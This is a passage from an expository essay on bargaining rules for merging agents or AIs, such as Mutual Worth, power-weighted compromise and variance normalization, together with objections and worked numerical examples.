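Armstrong's alternative starts from what merging parties give each other. Each allows the other's utility function to influence decisions that it used to make alone, and the value of this influence can set the scale. Each party's utility counts 0 at the default outcome, where the parties don't cooperate. It counts 1 at the outcome the party would choose if it also controlled all of the other's decisions. The parties then add up the rescaled utilities and maximize the total. Armstrong named this the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution. In the original units, each party's weight is

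1/(utility with full control − utility at the default).

A party with little to gain from controlling the other therefore gets a large weight. Armstrong's example is a meeting between the New Republic, which rules a galaxy, and a slug that may own one leaf. Suppose the Republic has a billion leaves, the slug has one, and each wants as many as possible. Controlling the slug would bring the Republic one more leaf, so each leaf adds 1 to the Republic's rescaled utility. Controlling the Republic would bring the slug a billion more, so each leaf adds a billionth to the slug's rescaled utility. The Republic's preferences dominate the sum, as Armstrong intended, and with these utility functions the Republic even gets the slug's leaf.

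Mutual Worth can leave a party worse off than disagreement would, unlike Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If the largest total comes from an outcome worth 1/2 to one party and −1/4 to the other, the merged agent chooses it, and the second party would have done better to stay out. But neither party can lose more than it could have gained from full control, because the total can't be below 0 (the default is always available) and the other party can't get more than 1.

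Armstrong defends these losses by arguing that parties who don't know whom they will meet are as likely to gain the 1/2 as to lose the 1/4, so on average they do better than under a rule that forbids losses. A similar argument is a reason to prefer Mutual Worth to giving each party the same fraction h of what control is worth to it. If Mutual Worth gives them fractions x and y, then x + y is at least 2h, so a party equally likely to be on either side expects at least h.

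One commenter objected that x and y are in different units. For the slug, 0.1 is a hundred million leaves, while for the Republic it is a tenth of a leaf. If a party is always on the large scale when it is weak and on the small scale when it is strong, averaging the two numbers doesn't show how many leaves it should expect. Armstrong replied that a party with many different goals could be weak or strong on either scale, but agreed that a proper answer would need probabilities for which parties it might meet.

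### Weights based on the odds of winning

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, ties compromise more directly to power. If two groups would otherwise fight for control of everything, they should divide it roughly according to each side's chance of winning. In one example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to remove most of them to reduce suffering. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so with even odds each expects 50 from a fight. A compromise that preserves what the ecologists value most and removes much of the rest might give each side 60.

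Mutual Worth gives power-based weights too if the default is a fight in which the winner takes everything. A party with a chance p of winning expects p times its range, so control of the other side is worth the remaining 1 − p. With two parties, 1 − p is the other side's chance. The weights are then in the ratio

p₁/range₁ to p₂/range₂,

which is range normalization with each party's utility multiplied by its odds. If the linear party has a 60 percent chance of winning, the result is the same as in the earlier 60-40 merger with scaled utilities.

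Such weights can give the weaker side too little. Tomasik also considers a case where the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. If the welfarists get a utility of a, the ecologists can get 100 − a²/100. Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 33 and the ecologists about 89, compared with an expected 20 and 80 from a fight. The implied weights on the 0-to-100 utilities are 40 and 60. With weights of 20 and 80, which match the odds of winning, the welfarists would get only 12.5 and would rather fight. The odds of winning set the least that each side will accept, which is different from its weight.

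Tomasik's example of two linear parties has the same problem as Alexander's 60-40 mix. In the example, a paperclip maximizer has twice the power of a staple maximizer. Tomasik sums their goals with weights of 2 and 1 and concludes that two thirds of the resources go to paperclips, but an agent that maximized this sum would make only paperclips. Tomasik also says that leverage can matter as well as power. If the staple maximizer knows how to build staples with paperclips inside, it can demand more than a third of the resources in return for doing so.

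Risk-averse parties gain most from avoiding a fight. Tomasik mentions egoists who each want just one immortal copy of themselves and would give up a small chance of winning everything to be nearly certain of getting that copy. The saturating party is in a similar position. If it has a 40 percent chance of winning a fight over 9,999 units, its expected utility from fighting is 0.4, the same as it would get from 0.67 units for certain. With 3 units at stake, it would accept 0.43 units instead of fighting. The least it will accept therefore hardly changes as resources grow, while the linear party always insists on at least 60 percent of them. Meeting both minimums leaves almost 4,000 of the 9,999 units, and the odds of winning don't determine who gets them.

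Parties who could never fight each other have no such odds. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) considers agents across the universe who cooperate because their decisions are correlated, and argues that they should all maximize the same "impartially weighted sum" of their utility functions.

### Diminishing returns can win too much

In the comments on *Gains from trade*, Dai raised two objections to Mutual Worth. The first concerns a party that is almost satisfied with what it has. In the example, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice's utility equals the amount she gets. Bob's rises by 1 over the first unit, by 0.1 over the next 0.9 units, and then stays flat.

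Control over Alice's unit would raise Bob's utility by only 0.1, so Mutual Worth multiplies his utility by 10. It leaves Alice's utility unchanged, because control over Bob's unit would raise hers by 1. As Bob's share grows from 1 to 1.9 units, his rescaled utility rises by 10/9 per unit, while Alice's falls by 1 per unit. The merged agent therefore gives Bob 1.9 of the 2 units, although he cares little about anything beyond his first.

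Armstrong accepted the calculation but attributed the result to Bob's low utility when he has full control, and said that diminishing returns matter only because they lead to this low utility. An agent can also get the larger share if its utility rises steeply at the right point. Suppose Alice's utility jumps to 2 once she has 1.05 units and rises no further. Total utility is then highest when she gets 1.05 units and Bob gets 0.95.

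The saturating party benefits in the same way as Bob. If it brings b units and the linear party brings a, then R = a + b and

k = b(1+b)(1+R)/a.

The table shows the result when the total is 99.

| Saturating party brings | Saturating party gets |
|---|---|
| 9.9 units (10%) | 10.0 units |
| 24.75 units (25%) | 28.3 units |
| 49.5 units (50%) | 70.1 units |
| 61.4 units (62%) | 99 units |

There is only one resource here and nothing is uncertain, so no transfer can help both parties. In every row, the linear party would have been better off without the merger.

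The default greatly affects how much each party gets. If the default is equal holdings, the saturating party gets 70.1 units. If it is a fight with even odds, k is 100 and the saturating party gets 9. A party that already owns 49.5 units is 99 percent satisfied, so control over the rest is worth little to it and its weight is high. A fight leaves it with only half of its best possible utility, so control is worth much more to it.

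The default also determines how the split changes as resources grow. If each party keeps contributing half of the growing total and they recompute their weights, the saturating party gets about 71 percent whether the total is 99 units or 9,999. If the default is a fight with even odds, its share falls from 9 percent to 1 percent over the same range.

A commenter pointed out that if Mutual Worth became standard, agents that can rewrite themselves would benefit from making themselves care very little about anything they don't expect to control. Their goals would really have changed, so inspecting their utility functions wouldn't expose a lie.

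Lying works as well, and Armstrong found no rule that prevents it. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) considers a liar who knows everyone's preferences. The liar picks a favorite among the outcomes the rule could allow and claims to dislike all the others so much that the rule excludes them. With some adjustments to keep the scales intact, this works under Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Mutual Worth. The first two rules never leave the honest party worse off than the default, but Mutual Worth allows losses, so a liar could push the honest party below it. If both parties lie, they usually end up at the default.

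### Two linear parties and random weights

Dai's second objection concerns two parties with linear utility and nearly equal holdings. Suppose Alice brings 1.01 units and Carol brings 0.99. Control over Carol is worth 0.99 to Alice, and control over Alice is worth 1.01 to Carol, so Alice has the slightly higher weight. The merged agent gives Alice all 2 units and Carol nothing. If Carol had brought slightly more than Alice, Carol would have gotten everything.

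Another commenter noticed that this can force an agent to turn down extra resources. If someone offers Alice 0.1 more units before the merger, on the condition that Carol gets 0.14 more, Alice has to refuse. Both would be richer, but Carol would then have 1.13 units to Alice's 1.11, and the merger would give everything to Carol.

Armstrong replied that any rule that maximizes a sum behaves like this. When both utilities are linear in the same resource, the frontier is a straight line, and a weighted sum is almost always largest at one of its ends. Dai took this as a reason to prefer rules such as Nash's, which can pick a point in the middle. Armstrong saw no advantage in a middle point, because a party's utility function already includes its attitude to risk, and a party with linear utility doesn't mind a fair gamble.

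That is correct for parties with equal chances of being on the winning side, but Alice often knows something about the other side. Dai asked what she should do if she is equally likely to meet Carol, who has slightly more than she does, or Dave, who has almost nothing. Under Mutual Worth, she is equally likely to lose everything or gain a tiny amount. Armstrong agreed that Alice would then prefer Nash's rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and said the argument had assumed complete ignorance about the other side.

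Armstrong also expected the problem to be rare, since real parties value different things and have a lot to gain from trade. A critic doubted this and gave the example of strangers who pass in the street without either handing over a wallet. Utility functions over small stakes are roughly linear, and people have similar preferences for money. The same could be true of two AIs that both want as much matter and energy as possible.

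When the frontier is straight, the parties can choose the weights at random. They bargain over a probability distribution, and a single draw from it sets the weights permanently. If the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of getting the higher weight, it expects 60 percent of the total, which is as good for it as a guaranteed 60 percent. This gives a precise meaning to a 60-40 merger of two linear parties, although the universe ends up with only one of the two products. The winner of the draw also gets all later resources, so the parties' expected shares stay at 60 and 40 percent whatever R turns out to be.

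Random weights are wasteful where the frontier curves. Suppose the linear and saturating parties have 3 units to divide and draw a weight k of 1 or 16 with equal probability. The saturating party gets either nothing or all 3 units, so its expected utility is 0.375, and the linear party expects 1.5 units. Fixing k at 6.25 still gives the linear party 1.5 units but raises the saturating party's utility to 0.6.

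Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, instead suggests adjusting the parties' utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves and has a single best point. The adjustment has to suit the amount of resources that later becomes available. For example, subtracting 0.001·x² from a utility of x hardly matters at 3 units, but beyond 500 units the adjusted utility falls as x rises.

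### Tom and Eve

In 2014, Dai described two people who trade before they know how much there is to divide. Tom, a total utilitarian, wants as much well-being as possible and cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve, an egoist, cares mainly about her own near future.

Tom and Eve think there is a 50 percent chance that the universe can support only about 10^120 computing operations, and a 50 percent chance that it can support at least 3^^^3, a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Tom has a million dollars and agrees to give all of it to Eve if the universe is small. In return, Eve agrees to give Tom $100,000 if the universe is large.

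Tom and Eve both want the deal, even though it looks lopsided. Almost all of the value Tom can hope for lies in the large universe, where even a little more money might help secure an enormous future. Eve can enjoy a million dollars equally well in either universe.

Dai then applied this to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed that such a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Dai observed that the delegates would make deals like Tom and Eve's, in which those who care most about the size of the future would trade their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Physicists once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but their best estimate is now around 10^120 operations. By Dai's reasoning, delegates who care little about the size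 of the future would control the parliament today.

### The same deal between the linear and saturating parties

The linear party is in Tom's position and the saturating party is in Eve's. Suppose R is equally likely to be 3 or 99. The parties can wait to learn R and then scale their utilities using only that total, or they can make a conditional agreement now using Segal's weights. With Segal's weights, k is about 58.6 whether R turns out to be 3 or 99.

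| | Units if R = 3 | Units if R = 99 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear party, bargaining after learning R | 2 | 90 | 46.0 |
| Linear party, agreeing beforehand | 0 | 92.3 | 46.2 |
| Saturating party, bargaining after learning R | 1 | 9 | 0.70 |
| Saturating party, agreeing beforehand | 3 | 6.7 | 0.81 |

Under the agreement, the linear party gives up its 2 units in the poor case and gets 2.3 more in the rich case. The saturating party triples its units in the poor case, where they matter most to it. Its utility there rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while its utility in the rich case falls only from 0.9 to 0.87.

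The linear party gives up most of the resources in the poor case, where R is 3, whichever scale the parties use. Borch's condition requires the same k in both cases, and each party will sign only if it expects to do at least as well as it would by waiting. Every agreement that meets these requirements gives the saturating party at least 2.33 of the 3 units in the poor case. If disagreement leaves both parties with nothing, Nash's rule applied to the whole plan gives the saturating party all 3 units in the poor case and 6.6 units in the rich case.

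The probabilities matter much more than the scale. Suppose R has only a 1 percent chance of being 99. By waiting, the linear party would expect 2.88 units and the saturating party a utility of 0.504. An efficient agreement that both prefer to waiting then gives the saturating party between 1.02 and 1.08 units, whatever R is. In the poor case, the linear party gives up less than a tenth of a unit. So Dai's conclusion that the linear side would have sold its influence in a small universe holds only if a large universe once seemed reasonably likely, or would be large enough to make up for its low probability.

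An unlimited universe is an extreme case of the second kind. If R has any chance of being infinite, the linear party's weight falls to zero and the saturating party gets everything whenever R is finite. The weight also falls to zero under range normalization without a limit on R. It is unclear whether the linear party should accept this. Any plan that gives it a fixed percentage of an infinite total has infinite expected utility for it, so expected utility doesn't rank 90 percent above 1 percent.

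### Whether a deal that nobody made is binding

Two AIs that merge before they learn R can build their agreement into the merged agent, which will carry it out even if the linear party regrets the deal when R turns out to be 3. Tom and Eve could sign a contract. The delegates in Dai's parliament would have to keep a promise that they would have made but never did.

The argument for keeping it comes from updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it received its evidence. The argument is open to doubt because the theory may be wrong, nobody has worked out what it implies for beings like humans, and the conclusion about the parliament is counterintuitive. Dai became more skeptical of the parliamentary model as a result, but pointed out that banning such deals also has a drawback. Without trades between theories, a person may choose one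 option even though another is at least as good according to every theory they take seriously.

Some critics thought that no imaginary deal was necessary. A philanthropist who splits her money between the present and the far future, and then learns that the universe is large, should give more to the far future simply because it now offers more. If the universe is small, she should give less. Fixed weights give the same result. But she still has to choose k, which sets how much one theory's gains count against another's, and an imaginary deal is one way to choose it. With k at 58.6, the linear party gets nothing in the small universe.

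Another reply is that the person should keep imaginary deals, but only those the delegates would have made earlier if they had known then what the person knows now. Otherwise, mistaken physics could go on governing the person's choices long after better evidence has replaced it, which would be odd.

This protects the linear side from outdated beliefs, but it also removes the reason to trade. If the delegates already know that R is 3, they have no rich case to trade against, so they divide 3 units. The saturating side gets 1 unit, just as when the parties bargain after learning R. Across both cases, the parties lose the gains from agreeing in advance. To get those gains, they must sometimes keep to a deal after learning that it went against them.

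A middle position would use the evidence from a particular moment, but any choice of moment favors someone. In the example, the linear side would want a date when a large universe seemed unlikely, since it then gives up almost nothing in the small one. Two merging AIs can use the date they sign. By Myerson's theorem, fixed weights would also make the timing irrelevant, but the parties would still have to choose those weights using the evidence they had at the time.

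A parliament also has to handle changes in the probabilities a person assigns to the theories. If it redistributes votes before every decision, delegates can't trade votes across time, and everyone loses the gains from those trades. If it settles all future decisions at once, the plan must cover what happens if the person later finds one theory more convincing. Merging AIs avoid this complication when their goals stay the same.

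### Parties who disagree about what will happen

In all of these deals, both sides gave each value of R the same probability. If their probabilities differ, they can also bet. Critch and Russell's cake example showed that an agent with fixed weights can't carry out such a bet. The example rests on Critch's proof that a Pareto-optimal agent must evaluate each party's utility using that party's own beliefs. The agent must also multiply each party's original weight by the probability that the party had assigned to what the agent has since observed.

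Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so the weights are now 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 9 × 30 = 270, while an even split scores 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200, so she gets all of it. If they had been only 60 percent sure of their predictions, the weights would have been 6 to 4 and the agent would have split the cake. Both would want this, since a bet would have given each an expected 18, compared with 20 from the split.

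The proof combines the two parties' views into one imaginary problem. A hidden coin flip decides whether the world works as Alice believes and her utility counts, or as Bob believes and his utility counts. Each party's starting weight is the probability of that party's result. An agent facing this problem would use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after each observation, and the updated probabilities are the new weights. When the parties have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

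The parties can bet on the size of R. Suppose the linear party is 90 percent sure that R will be 99, the saturating party is 90 percent sure that it will be 3, and they start with k = 4. If R is 99, k falls to 4/9 and the linear party gets everything. If R is 3, k rises to 36 and the saturating party gets everything. By its own beliefs, the linear party expects 89.1 units, compared with 88.4 if k stayed at 4. The saturating party expects a utility of 0.675 instead of 0.5. The weights change as soon as the parties learn R, even though nobody has rescaled a utility function.

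The theorem doesn't determine the original weights. Critch notes that ignoring one party completely is also Pareto-optimal, and that some weights would leave a party worse off than without a deal. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should learn from him before betting against him, and might give up some of her weight in return for the information.

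Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake laid out as a grid. The first party wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach another goal and believed the agent had a 20 percent chance of slipping to the wrong square on each move.

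When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for the second party's goal. Each success reduced that party's relative weight by a fifth. After eight successes in a row, that relative weight had fallen to 17 percent of its original value, and the agent turned toward the first party's goal. On a slippery lake, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and could never recover. Similarly, a party certain that R can't exceed some limit would lose all its influence if R exceeded it.

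One conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fair result to an efficient one that favors someone else. The reviewer also pointed out that parties may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely. Another reviewer thought the paper's rule would discourage cheating, since a party gains weight by predicting accurately.

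The bet on R shows that a party can still gain by misreporting its beliefs. Suppose the parties set k to 4 before they state their beliefs, and the saturating party claims to think that 3 and 99 are equally likely. If R is 3, k becomes 20 and it still gets all 3 units. If R is 99, k becomes 2.2 and it gets about half a unit instead of nothing. By its true beliefs, its expected utility rises from 0.675 to 0.71. Its true confidence that R is 3 was more than it needed to win all 3 units, so it could shift some of that probability to 99. Critch lists getting parties to report their beliefs and utilities honestly as an unsolved problem.

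Parties may also want to leave once they see they are losing the bet. At each step on the lake, Desai and colleagues estimated how much reward the losing party still expected by running 100 simulations in which the lake worked as that party believed. The second party stayed optimistic until the agent turned away from that party's goal, and then its expectations fell sharply. The first party lost hope after the first slip. A company or country that could still withdraw would be tempted to do so at that point, but an AI that had already transferred everything to the merged agent could not.

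## Scaling utilities by their variance, from 2013 onward

Range normalization uses only each party's best and worst outcomes. Variance normalization also takes account of the outcomes in between. The variance of a utility function is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Dividing a utility by its standard deviation gives it a variance of 1, so in the original units each party's weight is

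1/(standard deviation).

Like range normalization, scaling by variance removes the effect of arbitrary units. But variance is an average, so it depends on how much each outcome counts, and the parties must first agree on a distribution over outcomes. In the earlier example, the outcomes are (10, 0), (8, 6), (4, 9) and (0, 10). If each counts equally, the standard deviations are 3.84 and 3.90, and the merged agent picks (8, 6), as it does under range normalization. If (4, 9) and (0, 10) made up nearly all of the distribution, it would pick (4, 9).

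### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt (2013) gave two arguments for this method in an unpublished manuscript, *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences*. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) built on those arguments to give a fuller defense in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but think the arguments also apply to combining different people's utilities.

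Their standard is "equal say", meaning that theories a person finds equally probable should have equal influence over that person's decisions. Critics reply that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that if little is at stake according to a theory, we should represent it that way. This objection has less force in a merger, where a party that gets too little say can refuse to join.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that range normalization fails this standard. In their example, Sophie has 1 percent confidence in an absolutist theory that sorts almost all options into right and wrong and counts every lie as wrong. She has 99 percent confidence in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of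 agony on the second, so Sophie must not lie, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001 percent.

Variance normalization gives the absolutist theory less influence. A theory that sorts options into two groups has a large standard deviation relative to its range, while the utilitarian theory assigns most options similar utilities. But this helps Sophie only if extreme utilities are very rare. Suppose half of all options are wrong on the absolutist theory and the lie would save four people. Sophie should then lie only if the utilitarian theory's standard deviation is below 198 lives. If even one option in a trillion involves ten billion lives, the standard deviation is about 10,000 lives.

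Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reject scales based on the mean. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli had mentioned such scales to show that range normalization was only one of many seemingly fair choices. Sen's scale in effect equalizes the distance from the worst option to the mean, and Sepielli's equalizes the distance from the mean to the best option.

Suppose one theory assigns 0 to 99 options and −100 to one, while another assigns 0 to 99 options and 100 to one. The theories are mirror images, so they should get equal weight. But the best option is 1 above the mean on the first theory and 99 above it on the second, so Sepielli's scale gives the first theory 99 times the weight of the second. Sen's scale gives the second theory 99 times the weight of the first. Range and variance normalization weight the two equally.

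### Two arguments for variance

In the geometric argument, a party's influence is measured by how far its utility function is from complete indifference. With two outcomes, we can plot each utility function as a point whose horizontal and vertical coordinates are the utilities of the first and second outcomes. Functions on the diagonal assign both outcomes the same utility and never affect the merged agent's choice. The point (−4, 1) is 3.54 from the diagonal and the point (3, 4) is 0.71 from it, so the first has five times as much influence until we rescale them. With n equally weighted outcomes, the distance is √n times the standard deviation of the utilities, so equalizing the parties' distances also equalizes their variances.

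The result depends on how we measure distance. Equal say means equalizing the mean distance from the median if we add up the differences along each axis, or equalizing the range if we count only the largest difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct, though it has the advantage of treating all directions alike. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) proves that only the "round metric", which measures distance as on an ordinary sphere, respects the natural symmetries of the space of utility functions. The proof covers only smooth (Riemannian) metrics, which exclude both the summed and largest-difference measures.

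The second argument is based on voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election when we know nothing about the other votes. Suppose we know nothing about the other parties' utilities and give one party slightly more weight. This reverses the choice between two outcomes only if they were almost tied. The chance of that is proportional to the difference in the party's scaled utility between the two outcomes. When it happens, the party gains that difference, so its expected gain is proportional to the difference squared. The average squared difference between two random outcomes is twice the variance. Parties with equal variances therefore gain equally from a little more weight.

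If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the party gains, the same reasoning leads to equalizing the mean difference, the average gap between two random outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it more natural to count the gain. They prefer variance because it is the only scale that both arguments can support.

The assumption of ignorance fits a constitution for unknown members better than it fits two AIs that have inspected each other's utility functions.

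### Armstrong's comparison

Armstrong worked on the question with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but didn't share their preference for variance. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares five methods, and range normalization passes the most tests.

Armstrong was most drawn to the distance from the mean to the best outcome, because it measures how much an agent can achieve by choosing well instead of at random. The worst outcome seemed less relevant to him, and he worried that counting it would invite extortion. Variance normalization also counts bad outcomes. If someone finds a way to bring about (−20, 0) in the four-outcome example, and all five outcomes count equally, the first party's standard deviation rises from 3.84 to 10.8. The agent then switches from (8, 6) to (4, 9), as it did under range normalization.

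One of Armstrong's tests adds a copy of an existing option. This never changes the range, but it can change the mean and the variance. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give an example with four options that one theory values at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both variances are 54. If we split the last option into two versions with no important difference between them, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses weight. They fix this by giving each option a size and dividing that size when the option is split, which keeps both variances at 54.

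Variance normalization can also change the weights in response to information that nobody cares about. Suppose the second party cares about only one decision, and the agent will make it after seeing whether a proposal is in red or blue ink. A policy now needs a choice for each color. If we count all policies equally, good and bad choices partly cancel, which halves the variance of the second party's expected utility and raises its weight by 41 percent. Range normalization isn't affected. Armstrong considered this a serious problem, because we could never safely leave irrelevant details out of a model.

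Armstrong also mentions Cotton-Barratt's result, which he says he didn't fully understand, that variance normalization resists lying by a party that doesn't know the others' utilities. The voting argument may explain why. A party's reported utilities determine how often it changes the decision, and its true utilities determine what it gains, so its expected gain is proportional to the covariance between the two. Among reports with a variance of 1, this covariance is highest when the party reports its true utilities, rescaled. Under range normalization, the party would do best to score every outcome above its average as 1 and every other outcome as 0.

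This protection disappears when the parties know each other's utilities. In the four-outcome example, the exaggeration that helped the second party under range normalization also helps it under variance normalization.

### How growth acts through the distribution

To apply the method to the linear and saturating parties, suppose that every way of splitting R is equally likely. The linear party's standard deviation is R/√12. The saturating party's variance is

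1/(1+R) − (ln(1+R)/R)².

As R rises from 3 to 9,999, the standard deviation of the linear party's utility rises from 0.87 to 2,886, while that of the saturating party's utility falls from 0.19 to 0.01. With 9,999 units, 99 percent of splits give the saturating party at least 100 units, so almost every split nearly satisfies it. Dividing its utility by such a small standard deviation raises its weight, and k reaches about 290,000. The table compares the scales using the same distribution.

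| Saturating party's units, by scale | R = 3 | R = 99 | R = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to mean | 0.7 | 6 | 70 |
| Range | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Standard deviation | 1.1 | 17 | 537 |
| Mean difference | 1.2 | 24 | 1,519 |
| Mean distance from the median | 1.2 | 27 | 1,786 |
| Mean to best | 1.7 | 36 | 2,467 |

The scales give similar results at 3 units, except for the two that use the mean and one extreme, but at 9,999 units the highest amount is 35 times the lowest. Under variance normalization, the saturating party's amount grows roughly like R^(3/4), compared with √R under range normalization. Its share still falls as resources grow, from 38 percent to 17 and then 5 percent.

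A different distribution can favor the linear party. Suppose there are 9,999 units, and each party gets nothing with a chance of 0.5, 9 units with a chance of 0.49, and all of them with a chance of 0.01. The saturating party's utility now has a standard deviation of 0.45, because it often gets nothing. The linear party's is 994, almost entirely because of the 1 percent chance of getting everything. This makes k about 2,200, and the saturating party gets 46 units. Range normalization gives it 99 under either distribution.

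One commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a distribution in which the agent follows the favorite policy of a randomly chosen party. With our two parties, one of them gets everything. The standard deviation of each party's utility is then half its range, so the result is the same as under range normalization.

The variance, unlike the range, depends on how likely growth is. If we lower each party's chance of getting 9,999 units from 1 percent to 0.01 percent and raise the chance of 9 units to match, the saturating party gets 14 units instead of 46. With no chance of 9,999 units, it gets 2.2. Under range normalization, it gets 99 units as long as the parties consider 9,999 conceivable, however improbable. So variance normalization avoids giving full effect to a technology that may never exist, but the parties have to agree on probabilities instead of a limit.

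The same is true when a technology makes one new outcome possible. Adding (30, 0) to the four outcomes made the agent switch from (8, 6) to (4, 9) under range normalization, which hurt the first party. Under variance normalization, with all five outcomes counted equally, the agent picks (30, 0), and the second party's utility falls from 6 to 0. If (30, 0) makes up half of the distribution and the other four outcomes share the rest equally, the agent picks (4, 9) again.

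### Options at hand or all possible options

The parties can scale their utilities using only the options available in each decision, or set one scale using all the options they might ever face. Philosophers call these narrow and broad scaling. Narrow scaling renormalizes the weights for each decision, so the agent might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three options and three theories. We can read the theories as parties with 40, 30 and 30 percent of the weight.

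| | First party (40%) | Second party (30%) | Third party (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, narrow scaling makes the gap between them the same size for every party, so the side with more weight wins. The agent picks B over A with 70 percent of the weight, C over B with 70 percent, and A over C with 60 percent. If the parties scale once over all three options, the agent picks C over A, because the first party's gap of 2 units between them outweighs the other parties' gaps of 1.

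Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer broad scaling, which also allows a decision to matter more to one party than to another. Whether to lie may be very important on a Kantian theory and trivial on a utilitarian one, but narrow scaling treats the choice as equally important on both.

MacAskill and Ord also coauthored *Moral Uncertainty*, published the same year, which tentatively favors narrow scaling. MacAskill and colleagues argue there that people can at least estimate the spread of the options in front of them, whereas hardly anyone knows where an option ranks among all possible options. They doubt that an opponent could exploit the circular choices by charging the agent for each switch. They also dismiss the danger of strategic misreporting, because a theory isn't an agent that could misreport its ranking. That reply doesn't work for a merger, because the parties can lie.

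Broad scaling needs a distribution over everything the agent might face. If this were the agent's current beliefs, the weights would change with everything it learned, and the agent could knowingly make choices it would later regret. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead use the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign before seeing any evidence. Growth then doesn't change the weights, because the prior already covers every size of R. For merging agents, this amounts to fixed weights chosen in a particular way.

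Two parties may have different priors and so disagree about the variance of a utility function. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that combining preferences consistently requires a single set of probabilities anyway. Merging agents can avoid that requirement by using Critch's rule, which evaluates each party's utility by that party's own beliefs, but they would still need to agree on one distribution to set the scale.

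### Plans that are worse by every measure

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) raises a more serious objection to narrow scaling. Suppose you find two moral theories equally likely, and you are about to read an argument that will raise your confidence in one of them to 60 percent. If it supports the first theory, you will choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a risky option worth 5 on the first and 1 on the second. If it supports the second theory, the risky option will instead be worth 1 on the first and 5 on the second.

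With only two options, range and variance normalization both make the gap between them equally large on each theory. The theory with 60 percent probability therefore determines your choice, and you always take the risky option. If the first theory is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the argument will support it, so the plan's expected value on that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The expected value on the second theory is the same. Always choosing the safe option would be worth 4 on both theories, so you know in advance that your plan is worse whichever theory is true.

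Gustafsson adds a version in which a separate coin flip determines the options, because it may seem odd for the choice you face to depend on which theory the argument supports. The plan is still worse on both theories, with an expected value of 5.3 instead of 6.

Merging parties can have this problem even when they share beliefs and never change their weights for any other reason. Suppose R is equally likely to be 3 or 99, and every split of each total is equally likely. The parties can scale by variance after learning R, or use the average variance across both cases, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend.

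| | Saturating party if R = 3 | Saturating party if R = 99 | Linear party's expected utility | Saturating party's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling after learning R | 1.1 units | 17 units | 42.0 | 0.74 |
| One scale for both cases | 3 units | 10.7 units | 44.2 | 0.83 |

Both parties do better with a single scale, for the same reason that Borch's treaties keep k constant.

Gustafsson considers several ways to rescue the methods. In one, a person chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it. But they would then have to ignore new moral evidence, and it is hard to see why one moment should have authority over later ones. These objections matter less for merging agents, who aren't trying to find out whose goals are correct and can choose their plan on the date of the merger.

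Another proposal is to scale over all the plans available at the start. This avoids the bad plan, but makes today's choice depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson finds this dependence implausible for a morally conscientious person, but an agent carrying out a conditional agreement has to accept it.

Gustafsson also rejects the fundamental prior, asking why your past probabilities should affect what you ought to do now. He cites the economist Marcus Pivato's complaint that defenders of the prior add it only because their theory requires it. Gustafsson suggests keeping a single exchange rate between the theories instead. Any rate may be arbitrary, but a person who never changes it will not follow a plan that is worse on every theory. The same is true of a merged agent with fixed positive weights, if the parties share its beliefs.

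### When the variance is infinite

One advantage of variance normalization, according to MacAskill and colleagues, is that it can handle many utility functions that have no maximum. For example, if a party's utility is linear in resources, its variance is finite even when resources are unlimited, as long as very large amounts are rare enough.

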